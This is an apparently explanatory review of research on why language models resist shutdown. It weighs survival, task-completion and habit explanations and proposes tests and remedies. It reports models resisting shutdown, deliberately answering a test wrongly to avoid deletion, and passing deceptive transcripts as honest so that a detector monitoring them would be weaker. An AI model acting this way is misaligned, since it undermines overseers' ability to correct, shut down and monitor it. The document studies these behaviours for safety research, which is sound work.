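In conditions where models still resisted shutdown, Palisade also tried telling them that they would never run again. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as a modest rise in resistance among models that already resisted. The goal of finishing the task doesn't predict this rise, because shutdown would stop the task with or without the threat. But Palisade suspected that the dramatic wording led models to infer that they were in a fictional situation, as Landymore reports in *Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a “Survival Drive”*. Models also resisted when the researchers made clear that only the computer environment would be switched off, so resistance does not require a threat to the model.

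Other experiments remove the unfinished task. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model to compare a deployed system with a possible replacement, once as the deployed system and once as the replacement. If the model judges only by the performance figures, its verdict should be the same in both roles. Zhang and colleagues cite the finding that models favour themselves most when the successor is only slightly better. This suggests some bias towards whatever role the model is given, although judging a comparison is different from resisting a shutdown.

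In their own study, Zhang and colleagues gave 15 models tools and had a simulated person ask them to make decisions about themselves. In one pair of scenarios, the agent took a short knowledge test. It deliberately answered wrongly in 24% of runs when a high score would get it replaced and deleted, and in 5% when the score had no consequences. In another pair, the agent labelled transcripts used to train a deception detector. It passed off deceptive transcripts as honest in 21% of runs when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee.

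The knowledge test may partly measure confusion. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, studied a similar test in which a file said that models scoring above 50% would not be deployed. DeepSeek R1 scored at or below 50% in about 60% of runs, and its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score. Changes meant to clarify the user's intention reduced this to 4%, and reduced o3's rate from 32% to zero. But the changes also made the threat less prominent, for example by moving it to the bottom of the file, so the rates may have fallen partly because the models had less reason to underperform. The transcript result is harder to attribute to confusion, because information about who the detector will monitor doesn't suggest that the user wants wrong labels.

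Zhang and colleagues also changed what the agent stood to lose. Agents resisted in a way that blocked the desired outcome in 24% of runs when they faced permanent deletion, and in 12% when they faced a restricted mode instead. Cases where the agent cited its own fate fell from 10% of runs to 3%, while cases where it cited the task stayed at 12%. The change in stated reasons proves little alone, since agents naturally mention deletion less when nobody threatens it, but the halving of blocked outcomes is better evidence.

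We can now fill in the results. "Possible" means that the explanation allows the result but did not predict it.

| Change | Result | Survival | Finishing the task | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction clearly puts shutdown first | No resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 or o4-mini with Google DeepMind's wording; 2% in Grok 4 with Palisade's | Poor fit | Good fit | Possible |
| The instruction moves to the system prompt | More resistance | Poor fit | Poor fit | Possible |
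| No task is left | No resistance in the three models tested | Poor fit | Good fit | Good fit |
| The model is at stake but the task is not | More deliberate errors by newer models | Good fit | Poor fit | Poor fit |

These results weaken survival as an explanation of what Palisade saw. The evidence for survival in the last row comes mostly from other models facing different decisions, and it varies between models. Replacing deletion with restriction reduced blocked outcomes by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but hardly changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour. Some of these models may also have been enacting a character that fears deletion.

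A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected to attributing the behaviour to ambiguity. The commenter thought the models had worked out that avoiding shutdown would help with their task, but gave this less weight than an explicit instruction. On this view, any goal could produce resistance, and could produce more of it as models get better at planning. Neel Nanda, one of the investigators, distinguished this from a drive that a model brings to every task. If the reason to stay on comes only from the task in the prompt, a developer can add a rule that shutdown comes first, but a drive acquired in training might override that rule.

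### Separating the goal from the habit

It is still hard to tell whether the models had a goal of finishing the task or a habit of completing tasks, because both predict resistance during a task and compliance after it. The effect of the system prompt slightly favours the habit explanation, but someone who prefers the goal explanation could say that the models misunderstood which instruction had priority.

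Outcome devaluation could separate the two explanations, and one study comes close to it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recorded coding sessions and tested seven newer models 63,000 times. One request said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. In all three sets of sessions, models failed to comply with this request less often than with any other. In sessions with real developers, the failure rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop.

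A model that wants to produce useful work should behave like this. But in the same sessions, models ignored only 0.4% of requests that said a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, even though the halt did not make the work worthless. Perhaps models stop more readily whenever they get a reason. Every request also told the agent to stop, so the difference could come from obedience.

The models' stated reasons also don't show whether to explain the resistance by their goals or by their training. In about a quarter of the responses that did not comply in the developers' sessions, the model wrote that the task came first. After a warning that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply the fix quickly before the budget ran out. It could have written this because it wanted the program fixed or because training had rewarded it for finishing before a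 limit.

A better test would start with a model that still resists, such as Grok 4 with the instruction in the system prompt. The researchers would keep the problems, the instruction and the shutdown notice the same. Before the notice arrives, they would tell the model that another copy has already submitted all the answers and that the grader will ignore any others. In control runs, they would tell it the same thing about an unrelated set of problems. They would not add an instruction to stop in either case, because the model might then stop out of obedience.

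If the model resists in order to finish the task, it should resist much less often than in the control group. If it resists out of habit, it should resist about as often, because the unanswered problems and the obstacle are still there. The researchers should also ask the model what will happen to any further answers, to check that it understood. If the control group resists in 97% of runs, 100 runs in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 80%. The researchers should repeat the test with several wordings, in case one of them affects obedience in some other way.

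In another version, the task would still matter, but a different copy of the model would finish it after the shutdown. A model that only wants the task finished could then allow the shutdown. A habit triggered by obstacles would still produce resistance, and so would a goal of survival, if the model cares about its own copy continuing. The earlier test with no task left can help distinguish the habit from the survival goal, because a shutdown that interrupts no work might not trigger the habit.

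### Choosing a remedy

If a model resists because it values survival, an operator can reduce what it loses, for example by restricting it instead of deleting it. Developers could also train it not to care how long it runs. Thorstad describes a method by Cullen and colleagues that trains agents to be equally likely to choose a short or a long run and to do as well as possible within either. They measure this indifference by

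Neutrality = −Σ p(l) · log₂ p(l)

where p(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the longer one.

Thorstad objects that this method can make agents much less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or ten in a longer run if it first delays its shutdown. An ordinary agent would collect ten, while a fully neutral one would choose each run half the time and average 5.5. The method would also reduce resistance by an agent that only wants more time for its task, but clearer instructions might do the same with much less loss of usefulness.

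If a model's goal is to finish its task, the operator should state in those instructions that shutdown takes priority over the task and explain how to comply. The operator can also arrange for someone else to complete the work and tell the model so. When Zhang and colleagues made it clear that the work would continue without the agent, the share of runs in which it resisted and cited the task fell from 12% to about 6%.

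If a model resists shutdown out of habit, its training needs to change. Better wording may suppress the habit in every prompt that developers test, but a different prompt could still trigger it. Developers could instead interrupt training tasks at many different points and give full reward for stopping. This might also help if the model's goal is to finish its task, by teaching it that a task can properly end with a shutdown. Changing the training is therefore safer than relying on a prompt when a developer can't tell which explanation is right.

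But rewarding models for stopping whenever a message tells them to would also teach them to stop when they should carry on. Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests that agents should have ignored in files the agents read while working. Without a way to check who had sent a request, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 hidden requests. Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none of them, but it also failed to comply with 47.5% of genuine requests on the same set of tasks. When the researchers let agents check a request's signature, Qwen's failure rate on genuine requests fell to 11.7%. Some apparent resistance may therefore come from doubt about who is giving the order, and in those cases the remedy is a reliable way to verify the sender.

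Operators can also make shutdown happen by default, which may help even if they do not know why a model resists. When agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests had to carry out the shutdown themselves, they prevented it in 82% of the cases where they resisted. When the shutdown was already scheduled, agents objected slightly more often but prevented it in fewer than half of those cases.
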